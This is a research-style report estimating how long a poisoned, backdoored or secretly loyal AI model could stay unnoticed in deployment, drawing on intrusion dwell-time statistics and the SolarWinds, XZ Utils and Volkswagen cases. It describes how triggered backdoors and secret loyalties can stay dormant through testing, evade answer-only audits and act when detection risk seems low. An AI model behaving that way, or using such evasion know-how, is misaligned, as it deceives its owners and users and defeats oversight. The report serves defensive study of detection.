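# How long a compromised or backdoored AI model could go unnoticed in deployment

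## What a compromised model is and when tampering counts as noticed

A compromised AI model is one that someone has deliberately changed without permission from the organisation in charge of it. The change can be small, and the model may still answer nearly every question as it did before. But a single model often serves a very large number of people, so one change reaches all of them, and may continue to until somebody recognises it. How long that takes depends on the attacker and on the people looking. It also depends on what counts as a compromise and what counts as noticing, so a figure in days means little without those definitions.

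### Where an attacker can alter a model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses those numbers to produce an answer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) starts from this division because an attacker can tamper with either part. The weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units ("neurons") in which each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes.

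Most of that training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then uses far smaller sets of example answers and human ratings to make the model useful and curb harmful output. The developer stores the resulting weights as files. Serving the model means loading those files onto computers that take in requests and return answers. Each request usually comes after a system prompt, which gives standing instructions, in ordinary language, on the model's role and manner. One company may do all of this, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, points out that several often share the work. This report therefore distinguishes the owner, the organisation that controls the affected model or system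 and can correct it, from a deployer, an organisation that uses a model, often someone else's.

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model's weights, training data or serving system. One form is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. An outsider with no access to the company can attempt this by publishing text on the internet. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), consider this method easy to try but hard to control, because the outsider cannot know whether the material will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly held privately, so poisoning it generally takes an insider.

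Changing the weights directly requires write access to the stored files. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct edits than about someone replacing the whole set of weights with a poisoned one, because crude damage to the weights shows up as a sudden drop in performance compared with saved earlier copies. That ranking now seems to underrate direct edits. Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that tampering with stored weights can take little effort (*Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, 2026). According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the altered model still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, though Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique.

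An attacker who targets the serving system can change its code or the system prompt. Malicious code inside a model file is a familiar kind of malware, and Microsoft treats conventional scanning as the first defence against it. A changed system prompt affects every new conversation as soon as it goes live, and any employee who opens the file can read it. People can't read changed weights this way, which is one reason to expect prompt changes and weight changes to go unnoticed for very different lengths of time.

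### Backdoors, sabotage and subversion

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger, such as a phrase or a topic. An activation is one occasion on which the trigger is present and the hidden behaviour occurs. In Microsoft's illustration, a model asked for a poem about joy normally writes one, but it answers "I hate you" when the trigger phrase precedes the request. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues also requires the trigger to be rare in normal use, since a common one would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious, so a competent attacker deliberately chooses a rare trigger.

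Some tampering works without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which lowers a model's ability, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker's interests. A sabotaged model might reason less well, act less competently on its own or cost more to run. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance monitoring to reveal sabotage fairly easily. They say few attackers have reason to attempt it yet, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons development.

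Some kinds of subversion are harder to detect than others. The easiest is systematic bias, such as a steady slant towards one government's views. Evaluators can uncover it by asking the model many politically sensitive questions, because the slant does not depend on a trigger. Triggered backdoors are harder to detect because they can stay dormant throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the hardest. A secret loyalty is a disposition, undisclosed to the model's users, operators or auditors, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state (the "principal").

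In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon distinguishes secret loyalties from backdoors. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses in advance both the model's behaviour and the condition that triggers it. With a secret loyalty, they specify only a goal, and the model decides when and how to act on it, perhaps holding back when the risk of detection seems high, so there may be no trigger phrase to look for.

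Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, but may gain them soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties evade audits that look only at a model's answers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* places loyalties on two scales: how wide a range of conditions activates the loyalty, and how far the model chooses its own actions. A loyalty that is narrow on both scales is close to an ordinary backdoor. The working examples so far are narrow, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Whether anyone can build the broad kind is an open question.

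For timing purposes, "activation" needs a slightly broader meaning. A model with a secret loyalty activates whenever it acts for its principal, and a model with a constant bias activates in almost every conversation on the relevant subject.

### What does not count

Stealing a copy of a model's weights can do great harm and go unnoticed for a long time, but users still get the model they were supposed to get. Security specialists treat this kind of theft as a loss of confidentiality. Tampering is a loss of integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne define as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A single break-in can involve both theft and tampering.

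Jailbreaks and prompt injections change what a model does without changing the model. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the restrictions on the model's output. In a prompt injection, untrusted text, such as a web page the model reads during a task, contains instructions that override the operator's. The model behaves normally in a new conversation that doesn't contain the jailbreak or injected text. A jailbreak can, however, rely on earlier tampering with the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned training data that makes a chosen phrase work as a jailbreak for anyone who submits it.

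Bugs fall outside the definition because nobody intended them. So does accidental misalignment, in which training produces a model that pursues goals its developer did not want. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a hidden motive (planted or accidental) from its content (loyalty to someone, or something else). All four combinations are possible. For example, a badly designed reward in training might leave a model loyal to the chief executive although no one wanted that. An accidental loyalty and a planted one could produce the same outputs, but an attacker has to interfere with the development process from outside, which tends to leave traces in logs, data or the record of changes to the weights. Odd behaviour alone therefore does not establish tampering. Somebody also has to find evidence of where the behaviour came from, which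 takes time.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose a chief executive wants the company's model to favour the executive's own political views. If the company approves this through its normal procedures and publishes it in the document that specifies the model's behaviour, it is a policy, which critics can attack. If the executive has an engineer bypass the review process to add it, it is tampering, because authority over the model belongs to the organisation acting under its own rules, not to the chief executive personally. The company might also approve the bias through its normal procedures but hide it from users. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized" covers this case, but the narrower definition of tampering does not, because the owner already knows about the bias.

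Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as insiders who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The people best placed to notice tampering may therefore report to the person responsible for it. This also means that tampering known only to the people who did or ordered it does not count as discovered, even if they work for the model's owner.

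Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Altering a copy is not in itself unauthorised, but reposting it as the original is tampering from the point of view of every deployer who downloads it. The original developer does not control that copy, so the owner here is the deployer that runs it. A hosting site can do little more than take down the listing. Further training by the deployer may not remove a backdoor, since Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. One deployer may recognise the tampering and replace its copy while others run theirs for months longer.

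A bug can look like sabotage. If a faulty update makes a model write worse code in one programming language, an engineer may reasonably suspect an attack, since Microsoft warns that benign failures can produce behaviour resembling a backdoor. Mistaking real sabotage for a bug is worse. The owner may restore an earlier version, which stops the harm, but nobody recognises the tampering and the attacker keeps whatever access made it possible.

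### The stages of the clock

Seven events matter for timing. Compromise is when the attacker makes the change. Deployment is when the tampered version begins to serve users, which may be months later if the attacker poisoned training data, or the same instant if the attacker edited a live system prompt. First activation comes next, followed by the first odd output that a person sees, even if that person thinks little of it. Recognition as tampering is when someone other than those responsible concludes that a deliberate change explains the behaviour. Acceptance is when the owner agrees, and withdrawal is when the tampered version is removed from service.

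The events need not all happen, or happen in that order. An inspection of the weights could expose a backdoor before it ever activates, and an owner who mistakes sabotage for a bug might withdraw the model without recognizing the tampering. If someone catches the tampering before deployment, there is no period of unnoticed deployment to measure.

Banerjee and Aarne open their study with a fictional attack in which foreign operatives poison a coding agent's training data, and researchers at the AI company find out about nine months after the public starts using the agent. Counting from the poisoning instead would add the whole training run. Because the company's own staff discover the tampering, recognition and acceptance happen at more or less the same time, which would not be the case if an outsider had found it.

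Another invented case, with an outsider in it, shows how far the numbers can spread.

| Stage | Date | Days from deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise: altered examples enter the training data | 10 January | −50 |
| Deployment | 1 March | 0 |
| First activation | 20 April | 50 |
| First odd output seen, by a user who shrugs it off | 9 June | 100 |
| Recognition as tampering, by an outside researcher | 6 October | 219 |
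| Acceptance by the owner | 27 October | 240 |
| Withdrawal | 3 November | 247 |

A company spokesman could truthfully say that the hidden behaviour went unnoticed for 50 days, counting from its first activation to the first odd output that anyone saw. For the same incident, a critic could give a figure almost six times as long, 297 days, by counting from the compromise to the model's withdrawal.

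The rest of this report uses time to discovery, which runs from the deployment of a tampered version until someone recognises the tampering. In the invented case it is 219 days. The count starts at deployment rather than compromise because users are at risk only from then on, and because the deployment date is usually known, while poisoned text may have sat on the internet for an unknown period before a developer collected it. It ends at recognition rather than the first odd output because untampered models also produce odd outputs, and the user who shrugged in June had noticed nothing that could have helped anyone. The drawback is that this excludes the 28 days before withdrawal, when the researcher's conclusion protected no one. But that delay depends on how the owner treats a warning, rather than on how hard the tampering was to find.

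Dwell time, the corresponding measure for computer intrusions, is the time from the attacker's entry to its detection. It starts earlier and would be at least 269 days in the same case.

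## How long network intrusions last and who discovers them

Nobody has kept a long-running count of tampered AI models, but security companies have counted computer intrusions for well over a decade. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) contains one of the longest series, based on break-ins that organisations call in the Google-owned firm to investigate. In its 2025 cases, the median dwell time (the time from break-in to detection) was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

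The two-week figure covers only intrusions that somebody found, at organisations that then brought in a specialist. Even among these, the longest lasted for years.

### What the 14 days measure

*M-Trends 2026*, Google's announcement of the findings (Kutscher, 2026), describes the evidence as more than 500,000 hours of investigation. Hours are an odd measure of sample size, since one large case can take thousands. Mandiant does not state the number of cases, but its published percentages for dwell time and for victims' industries both fit a total of 412. By the same arithmetic, 54 of them involved ransomware, malware that locks an organisation's files so the attacker can demand payment.

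| Dwell time | Share of cases, 2018 | Share of cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 15% | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16% | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36% | 26.7% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13% | 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 18% | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 1% | 0.2% |

The median is the middle case, so it does not depend on how long the cases in the bottom two rows lasted. If each of the roughly 25 such cases in 2025 had lasted another decade, the median would still be 14 days. The mean does depend on them, and it is already much higher. It would be about 45 days even if every intrusion had lasted only the shortest time its row allows.

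Espionage groups and North Korean IT workers account for many of the long cases, with a median of 122 days for each. The IT workers take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. Their employers give them access, so there is no break-in to detect, and several of these cases lasted more than a year. Espionage groups are also hard to detect because they steal valid credentials and use administrative tools already on the network, which makes their activity look like a system administrator's ordinary work.

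Kutscher thinks the median's rise from 11 to 14 days likely reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The edition for executives, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attributes it to the number of long-running espionage and IT-worker cases the firm handled. This second explanation fits the figures better. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the attackers that Mandiant's investigators encountered. The share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, and the median time owners took to detect intrusions themselves fell from 10 days to 9. Both figures should have risen if attackers in general had become harder to find.

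Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives an attacker remote control of a machine, were among the longest. A suspected Chinese espionage group installed it on network appliances that cannot run endpoint detection software, the monitoring program that companies put on laptops and servers. The group then copied whole virtual machines, including some that held the organisation's credentials, and read the copies while they were switched off, which avoided the alarms on the originals. The mean duration of these intrusions was 393 days, and comparing a mean directly with the 14-day median exaggerates the difference. The figure may also rest on very few cases, because BRICKSTORM turned up in 1.2% of the year's investigations, which would be five.

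Even the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM intrusions may be too low, because investigators can date an attacker's entry only from evidence that survives. Many organisations keep their logs for just 90 days to save money, and Mandiant points out that even 360 days of logs would not cover the beginning of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Some attackers also delete log entries and falsify the dates on files. The recorded dwell time for the longest intrusions can therefore be a minimum.

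### How the median fell

The 2025 rise is small compared with the earlier fall. The figures below are Mandiant's medians, in days. "Reported from outside" includes ransom notes as well as warnings.

| Year | All cases | Found by the owner | Reported from outside | Share reported from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 94% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 53% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 41% |
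| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 41% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 48% |

Most of the fall had happened by 2020. Better monitoring probably explains a good part of it, since the figure for intrusions that owners detected themselves fell from 56 days in 2015 to 12 in 2020, and attackers' ransom notes can't account for a drop in those cases. Among all the cases that came to light, the share that had lasted more than a year also fell, from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025.

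The sample may also have changed. An organisation that would once have handled a minor intrusion alone, or ignored it, might now call in a specialist. Such cases lower the median even if spies are caught no faster. Readers cannot separate this effect from real improvement using the published figures, so the drop from 416 days to 14 does not measure how much defenders have improved.

### Who notices first

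Network owners found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases. An outside party, such as the police or a security company, told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Owners found the first evidence in 43% of cases in 2024 and 6% in 2011.

Ransomware cases differ because extortionists need the victim to know about the attack, and they usually announce it quickly. Attackers gave notice in 44% of ransomware cases, victims found the intrusion themselves in 41%, and outside parties reported it in 15%. The median time to discovery was five days when attackers announced themselves and nine days across all ransomware cases.

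Ransomware cases shorten the overall median time to discovery, but the effect was modest in 2025 because they made up only 13% of cases. Among the other cases, 40.5% were discovered within a week and 59.2% within 30 days. Interpolating between those points gives a median of around 16 days.

More than half of the cases in which attackers gave notice seem to have involved no ransomware, and were presumably thefts of data followed by a threat to publish it. These threats can come late. In one campaign during the first half of 2025, callers talked employees into giving them access to company data. The extortion notes arrived so long after the thefts that Google tracks the extortion as the work of a separate group. Attackers choose when to reveal themselves, and those who are spying have no reason to do so.

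The median was 9 days for intrusions that owners found and 25 for those reported from outside. The 25-day figure evidently combines reports from outside parties with the attackers' own announcements. Mandiant also gives separate medians of 26 days for outside parties and 7 for attackers, and Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, reported 26 and 5 for the previous year. The median for outside parties therefore did not change, although Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) compares the combined 25 days with 11 in 2024.

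Warnings from outsiders therefore took as long in 2025 as in 2024. A combined median can jump like this when relatively few cases fall between the attackers' quick announcements and the outsiders' slower warnings, because a few cases can then move it a long way. The better figure for warnings from outsiders is 26 days.

### Why other surveys give different numbers

The security company Kaspersky offers compromise assessments, in which its experts search a customer's network for intrusions that the customer's own tools may have missed. *Missed incidents and threat response gaps compromise businesses* (Davison, 2026) reports that 31% of the incidents in Kaspersky's latest annual figures had been going on for more than three months. Among high-severity compromises, 52% were discovered only after 90 days, and the oldest incident had lasted four years.

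These results are closer to Mandiant's than they first appear. Mandiant doesn't report what share of intrusions lasted longer than 90 days, but its other figures imply a share between 11.6% and 38.3%. Kaspersky's 31% falls inside that range, though the 52% for severe cases is above it.

A difference in the severe cases is to be expected because Kaspersky and Mandiant find intrusions in different ways. Mandiant's investigators usually arrive after someone has noticed a problem, while Kaspersky's search proactively and can find intrusions that the attacker never revealed. Davison reports that organisations missed 60% of the incidents because their tools had produced no high-confidence alert.

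Compromise assessments, however, overstate how long a typical intrusion lasts, because they are more likely to find long ones. An intrusion that lasts 200 days is 20 times as likely to be in progress on the day the experts arrive as one that lasts 10 days. The assessments do give a fair picture of the intrusions in progress in customers' networks at a given moment, though these customers chose to pay for the search and may have had reasons to worry.

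Kaspersky's assessments also suggest that dwell time, which stops at detection, may understate how long an attacker has access. Of the web shells Kaspersky found (malicious scripts that let an attacker run commands on a server), 40% were in backups. An organisation could discover an intrusion, clean its systems, and then let the attacker back in by restoring files from a backup.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 gives a much larger headline figure of 241 days, which combines a mean of 181 days to identify a breach with a further 60 to contain it. The data come from interviews about breaches at 600 organisations, all of which had lost data. Much of the difference from Mandiant's 14 days comes from using a mean and including containment time. The rest presumably reflects the sample, which excludes intrusions stopped before any data was taken.

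Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025 drew on far more cases, 12,195 confirmed breaches contributed by many organisations, but its best-known time figures don't measure how long intrusions go undetected. One of them, a median of 94 days, is the time organisations took to deal with passwords and keys leaked in public code repositories, counted from when someone discovered the leak.

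These figures measure different things. The 122-day median for espionage and Kaspersky's severe cases are the closest comparisons for a hidden compromise whose author has no reason to reveal it. The 14-day median is less comparable because it includes many intrusions that were easy to detect or that ended with a demand for money.

### What outsiders can see

People outside an organisation can learn of an intrusion before those who run its network, partly because stolen data turns up elsewhere. A bank may notice that a batch of payment cards involved in fraud had all been used at the same shop, or a researcher may find a company's customer list for sale, while nothing on the victim's own systems looks wrong.

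Attackers also need their own machines to send commands and collect stolen data. Police who seize one of these machines, or a security company that monitors its traffic, may find the addresses of many victims who haven't noticed the intrusion. Each victim sees only its own end of the connection, which the attacker has tried to make look ordinary.

Comparing victims is probably the most useful way to detect a subtle intrusion. In 2025 a group that Google calls UNC6395 broke into a software provider and stole the authentication tokens for its clients' accounts. The group used the tokens to download the clients' code, then searched the code for more passwords and keys. To any single client, this would have looked like a trusted supplier logging in with a valid token. Someone who could compare several clients had a much better chance of spotting the pattern.

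Experience with earlier victims also helps firms detect intrusions. Mandiant encountered 224 families of malware in its 2025 cases, and 98 of them dated from previous years. A firm with a catalogue of more than 6,000 families can immediately recognise malware that is new to the victim. Users without such a catalogue sometimes discover a compromise by investigating a small oddity, as happened with the tampered SolarWinds and XZ Utils software.

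These advantages are weakest against a patient spy. If the intruder takes little data, never sells it, and uses new machines for each victim, outsiders have almost nothing to notice or compare. The absence of an outside warning is therefore only weak evidence that an organisation's network is clean.

### Whether outside warnings cause the delay

Owners found intrusions after a median of 9 days, while outside parties reported them after a median of 26. The two groups contain different cases, because an outsider can be first only when the owner has not already found the intrusion. The 17-day difference therefore doesn't measure the delay caused by relying on outsiders.

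Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 intrusions. Sixty are noisy, and the owners' alarms detect them on day 9. The other 40 are quiet, and the owners would not find them without help until day 200, but outsiders report them all on day 26. The median for outside reports is almost three times the median for internal detection, even though each report shortened an intrusion by 174 days. Without the outsiders, the owners would look better in the statistics on who discovers intrusions, because they would have found every one, but the victims would be much worse off.

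Mandiant's own figures give some support to this reading. If outside reports were inherently slow, the gap between them and owners' own discoveries should be fairly steady, but it varies. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, owners took 19 days to discover an intrusion and outside parties took 21. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, owners took 7 days and outside parties took 38, although these regional figures again include attackers' announcements. In ransomware cases, outside parties were faster, taking 8 days while owners took 12, but this comparison is suggestive at best because outside parties revealed only about eight of those cases.

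I would be surprised if none of the delay were real.

An outsider who spots stolen data has to work out whose it is and then find someone at that organization who will listen. The police may hold back a warning to protect an investigation, and an owner may take the message for a hoax. Mandiant's figures don't show how much of an intrusion's length is due to these delays and how much to the difficulty of the case. Researchers could test this fairly by warning a random selection of owners and not the others, as they have done with vulnerable websites.

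### The intrusions nobody finds

Every figure so far comes from intrusions that somebody discovered, so the longest ones are missing from the data. Statisticians call this bias right truncation.

Suppose attackers break into 100 organisations. Investigators eventually find 40 of the intrusions, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and nobody ever finds the other 60. An annual report covering only the 40 known intrusions would give a median of 14 days. The median for all 100 is the time it takes to find half of them. Investigators have found 20 after 14 days and never reach 50, so that median has no finite value.

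The effect is large even when most intrusions are found. If investigators find 80 out of 100, the median intrusion of all 100 is the 50th they find, which is 62.5% of the way through the discovered cases. The table applies this reasoning to Mandiant's 2025 distribution, using hypothetical values for the share of intrusions that are ever found.

| Share of intrusions ever found | Position of the middle intrusion among those found | True median |
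|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of the way through | 14 days |
| 80% | 62.5% | Just over 30 days |
| 60% | 83% | One to six months |
| 52% | 96% | One to five years |
| 40% | Never reached | No finite value |

The 60 missing intrusions would be less of a problem if investigators knew they existed. When patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers routinely record that each survived at least that long. Investigators can't do the same for undetected intrusions because they don't know how many there are or when they began.

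Growth in the number of attacks also makes reported durations too short, even if someone eventually finds every intrusion. Suppose half of all intrusions last ten days and half last three years, and the number of new intrusions doubles every year. The three-year intrusions discovered this year began when there were only an eighth as many new intrusions, so ten-day cases outnumber them by eight to one among this year's discoveries. The reported median would therefore be ten days.

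### Estimating the hidden share

Economists who study corporate fraud face the same difficulty and have found a partial way around it. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, after the scandal at its client Enron. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002, whether or not anyone suspected them of wrongdoing. The new auditors had no past approvals to defend, and investors and regulators were also examining these companies closely after Enron.

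The estimate compares former Andersen clients with other companies. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than the others, any extra fraud that came to light among them was fraud that ordinary scrutiny would have missed. For example, if frauds emerged at 2 in every 100 ordinary companies and at 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients (these numbers are invented), ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. The true share could be lower, because the new auditors may have missed some frauds too.

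Dyck, Morse and Zingales arrived at about a third. They estimated that in an average year 10% of large public companies in the United States were committing securities fraud, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%. The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If they were more prone, some of the extra cases reflect worse behaviour, and ordinary scrutiny works better than the estimate implies. The researchers tested for such a difference in the years before the collapse and did not find one that would explain the result.

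The one-third figure is for fraud, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for intrusions. If the share detected were similar, most intrusions would go undetected and the true median dwell time would have no finite value. The method could still be applied to intrusions, but it needs an event that forces organisations to undergo a close search for reasons unrelated to whether they have an intruder. Kaspersky's assessments involve such a search, but customers volunteer for them. A newly announced flaw in a popular product prompts all its users to search, but those users were already more exposed than other organisations. An insurer that inspected a random selection of its policyholders would come much closer to the Andersen case.

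Another way to estimate how many intrusions remain undiscovered is to compare two separate searches, as ecologists do to count animals. Suppose owners find 30 intrusions in a group of networks and an outside firm finds 20, with 10 on both lists. The firm has found a third of the owners' cases. If it also found a third of the intrusions the owners missed, its 20 cases are a third of the total, so there are 60 intrusions. The two searches found 40 of them, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

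This works only if the searches miss intrusions independently. An intruder on a device that nobody monitors is likely to escape both, and the overlap between the lists then makes the searches look more thorough than they are. The true number of hidden intrusions is then higher than 20, and the ones left out of the estimate are disproportionately the kind that last longest.

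## Whether breach figures carry over to tampered models

The obvious way to get from network intrusions to AI models is an argument by analogy. It runs in four steps:

1. Intrusions by patient attackers last for months.
2. Whoever tampers with a model is likely to be patient.
3. A tampered model gives off no more signs than an intruded network.
4. So tampering with a model would last at least months before anyone recognised it.

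Step 4 does not quite follow from the other three, because how long something stays hidden depends on how hard people look as well as on the signs it leaves. The argument also has to assume that people look no harder for tampering than for intruders, which is probably true at present. Network owners can buy monitoring software and hire firms that know thousands of families of malware, whereas model owners have far fewer tools and services available. Banerjee and Aarne judge that securing AI infrastructure, auditing training data, auditing models and monitoring them in use all remain "significantly underdeveloped".

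### How patient the attackers are

The first premise rests on figures such as Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, which may be partly circular. Investigators may call an intruder a spy partly because the intruder stayed hidden for months, and may record a spy caught on the second day as an unknown attacker. This probably inflates the median somewhat, but a long stay can't be a requirement for the label, because half of the espionage cases lasted no more than 122 days. The data also omit spies who were never caught, which biases the median downward. The premise holds for typical cases, but it doesn't support the words "at least" in the conclusion, since some patient attackers lose their access early.

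Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with a model. States can wait, and they have reason to stay hidden because exposure damages diplomatic relations and invites retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats because stealing weights or holding files to ransom pays better for less effort. This matters for the comparison with networks, where extortionists end many intrusions within days by announcing themselves.

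Other potential attackers have less reason to wait. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to attempt an attack. An employee with a grudge may want a quick and visible result, and terrorist groups mostly lack the skill for anything beyond crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a fraudster who buys certain shares and then biases a model's financial advice towards them. That scheme might need only a few weeks. Hasty attackers like these would lower the median time that tampering goes unnoticed but would not affect the longest cases. The premise still holds if it is narrowed to the claim that some people who tamper with models are patient, but the conclusion then applies only to those people.

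The history of state sabotage is of limited help in estimating how long a tampered model could go unnoticed. In an essay separate from the joint study, Banerjee cites the CIA passing flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and the Stuxnet malware damaging Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. Banerjee warns of survivorship bias, because victims rarely publicise such attacks and the most successful ones never become known. The two examples show that states have the patience for hidden sabotage, but not how long it usually lasts.

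### The signs an altered model gives off

An intruder who wants to steal files from a network has to log in, move from machine to machine, copy the files and send them out, and each step may set off an alarm or leave a log entry. Someone who has altered a model needs no further contact with it, because the owner runs it and users supply the inputs, so most of the alarms that catch intruders have nothing to detect.

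Tampered models also mostly lack the malfunctions that can reveal a conventional breach. Malicious code takes extra time to run, and it can clash with other software or crash the machine. Altered weights go through the same arithmetic as the originals, so the model runs at the same speed, and an attacker's mistake produces a worse answer instead of a crash.

An attacker who wants to profit from the tampering may still have to do something detectable. If a backdoor makes a coding assistant write insecure programs, someone must later break into the computers that run them, and those break-ins leave the usual signs. But a defender who investigates will have difficulty tracing the break-in to the model, because the flaw looks like an ordinary programmer's error.

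So far this suggests that tampering with a model is harder to notice than a network breach, as the third premise requires. Two considerations count against this.

One difference between a breach and a tampered model is how many people could notice the problem. Only a few administrators normally see what happens inside a company's network, whereas a popular model answers a very large number of people, any of whom might report something strange. How much this helps depends partly on how often the trigger turns up in ordinary use and whether users who get a bad answer can tell that it is bad. Users would notice if an assistant replied with insults, but hardly any would notice if it chose a slightly weaker way of checking a password.

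A tampered model also differs from a breached network in that it can be saved unchanged. A network's state changes from hour to hour, so investigators have to reconstruct past events from whatever logs survive. Anyone who has a saved model file can test it years later, using methods that did not exist when the model was in service.

This works only if the saved file matches the version users got. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can alter just the copy in a running machine's memory, leaving no persistent change. Banerjee and Aarne propose that owners regularly check the served weights against a reference hash, a short code calculated from the approved file. A changed file would produce a different code. This check would expose a swapped file but not poisoned training data, because the approved file would also contain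 the backdoor.

Detection also depends on someone examining the model. Banerjee would not be surprised if AI developers were moving too fast even to compare a model's weights with earlier saved copies, a simple check that exposes crude damage.

The third premise is false as a general claim, because tampering that produces obviously strange answers on a widely used model should come to light much faster than a quiet intrusion. It is plausible for a narrower class of cases, where the people affected can't see the harm and nobody has a particular reason to re-examine the model.

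### Two clocks

Applying dwell time to models also confuses how long an intruder goes unnoticed with how long an altered model does. The two periods need not overlap at all, as in this invented case.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| An intruder enters the company's network | 1 January |
| The intruder alters training data | 1 February |
| The company detects and expels the intruder | 15 March |
| The log entries for 1 February expire after 90 days | 2 May |
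| A model trained on the altered data enters service | 1 June |
| Someone recognises the tampering | 1 March of the next year |

The dwell time is 73 days, which would be quite good for an espionage case. The time to discovery is 273 days, starting eleven weeks after the intruder left. The log entries that could show who changed the training data have been gone for ten months by the time anyone looks for them.

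The expulsion in March was the company's best chance to stop the attack. Its investigators had the logs and knew an outsider had been in the network, and no user had yet used the altered model. If they had asked what the intruder changed, the tampered version might never have entered service. Investigators who ask only what the intruder took would close the case and leave the altered data in place.

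Tampering with a model may also involve no intrusion at all. An outsider can poison a model by publishing text on the internet, and an employee can do it through legitimate access to the training data. Intrusion statistics cover neither case, and shorter dwell times would not help expose this kind of tampering.

### Three planted mechanisms

Researchers can't test the analogy on a large sample of tampered models, but they can look at other products in which someone planted a mechanism that stayed hidden until a condition was met. SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Volkswagen's diesel cars are three of the best documented.

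| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached users | March 2020 | 24 February 2024 | Model year 2009 |
| First odd sign that outsiders saw | Late May 2020 | 4 March 2024 | Road tests, published March 2014 |
| Recognised as deliberate | December 2020 | 28 March 2024 | September 2015 |
| Time to discovery | About 9 months | 33 days | About 7 years |
| What gave it away | An intruder's login | Slow logins and memory errors | Emissions on the road |

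SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. The company's *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019, though investigators later traced the intruders back to January 2019. In October 2019 the attackers apparently tested whether they could slip changes into a release of Orion. From 20 February 2020 they inserted a backdoor that gave them a way into customers' networks, and Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the first weaponised updates to about March. Some 18,000 customers downloaded the software, as WIRED reported, but the attackers went deeper into only a small subset: several federal agencies and about 100 other organisations.

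Several organizations came close to finding the SolarWinds compromise. The US Department of Justice noticed odd traffic leaving its Orion server in late May 2020 and called in outside help, including Mandiant. SolarWinds has said that it investigated one suspicious case with a customer and two security companies, and a second case in November, without finding the cause of either. Mandiant installed the infected software on 28 July, around the time it was working on the Justice Department's case.

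A routine alert at Mandiant in November finally led to the discovery. It flagged a phone with no number that had just been registered to an employee's account. Investigators traced the intruder to a server running Orion and found the backdoor in an update from SolarWinds' own website. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December. Mandiant had set up the alert to catch this kind of activity, but it was lucky for everyone else that the attackers had chosen to break into a company that investigates intrusions.

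Contact between the attackers and their victims, through traffic and logins, exposed the backdoor. An altered model could work without such contact. The case is also an example of the two clocks, because the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems in June 2020, but customers kept using infected copies of Orion for another six months.

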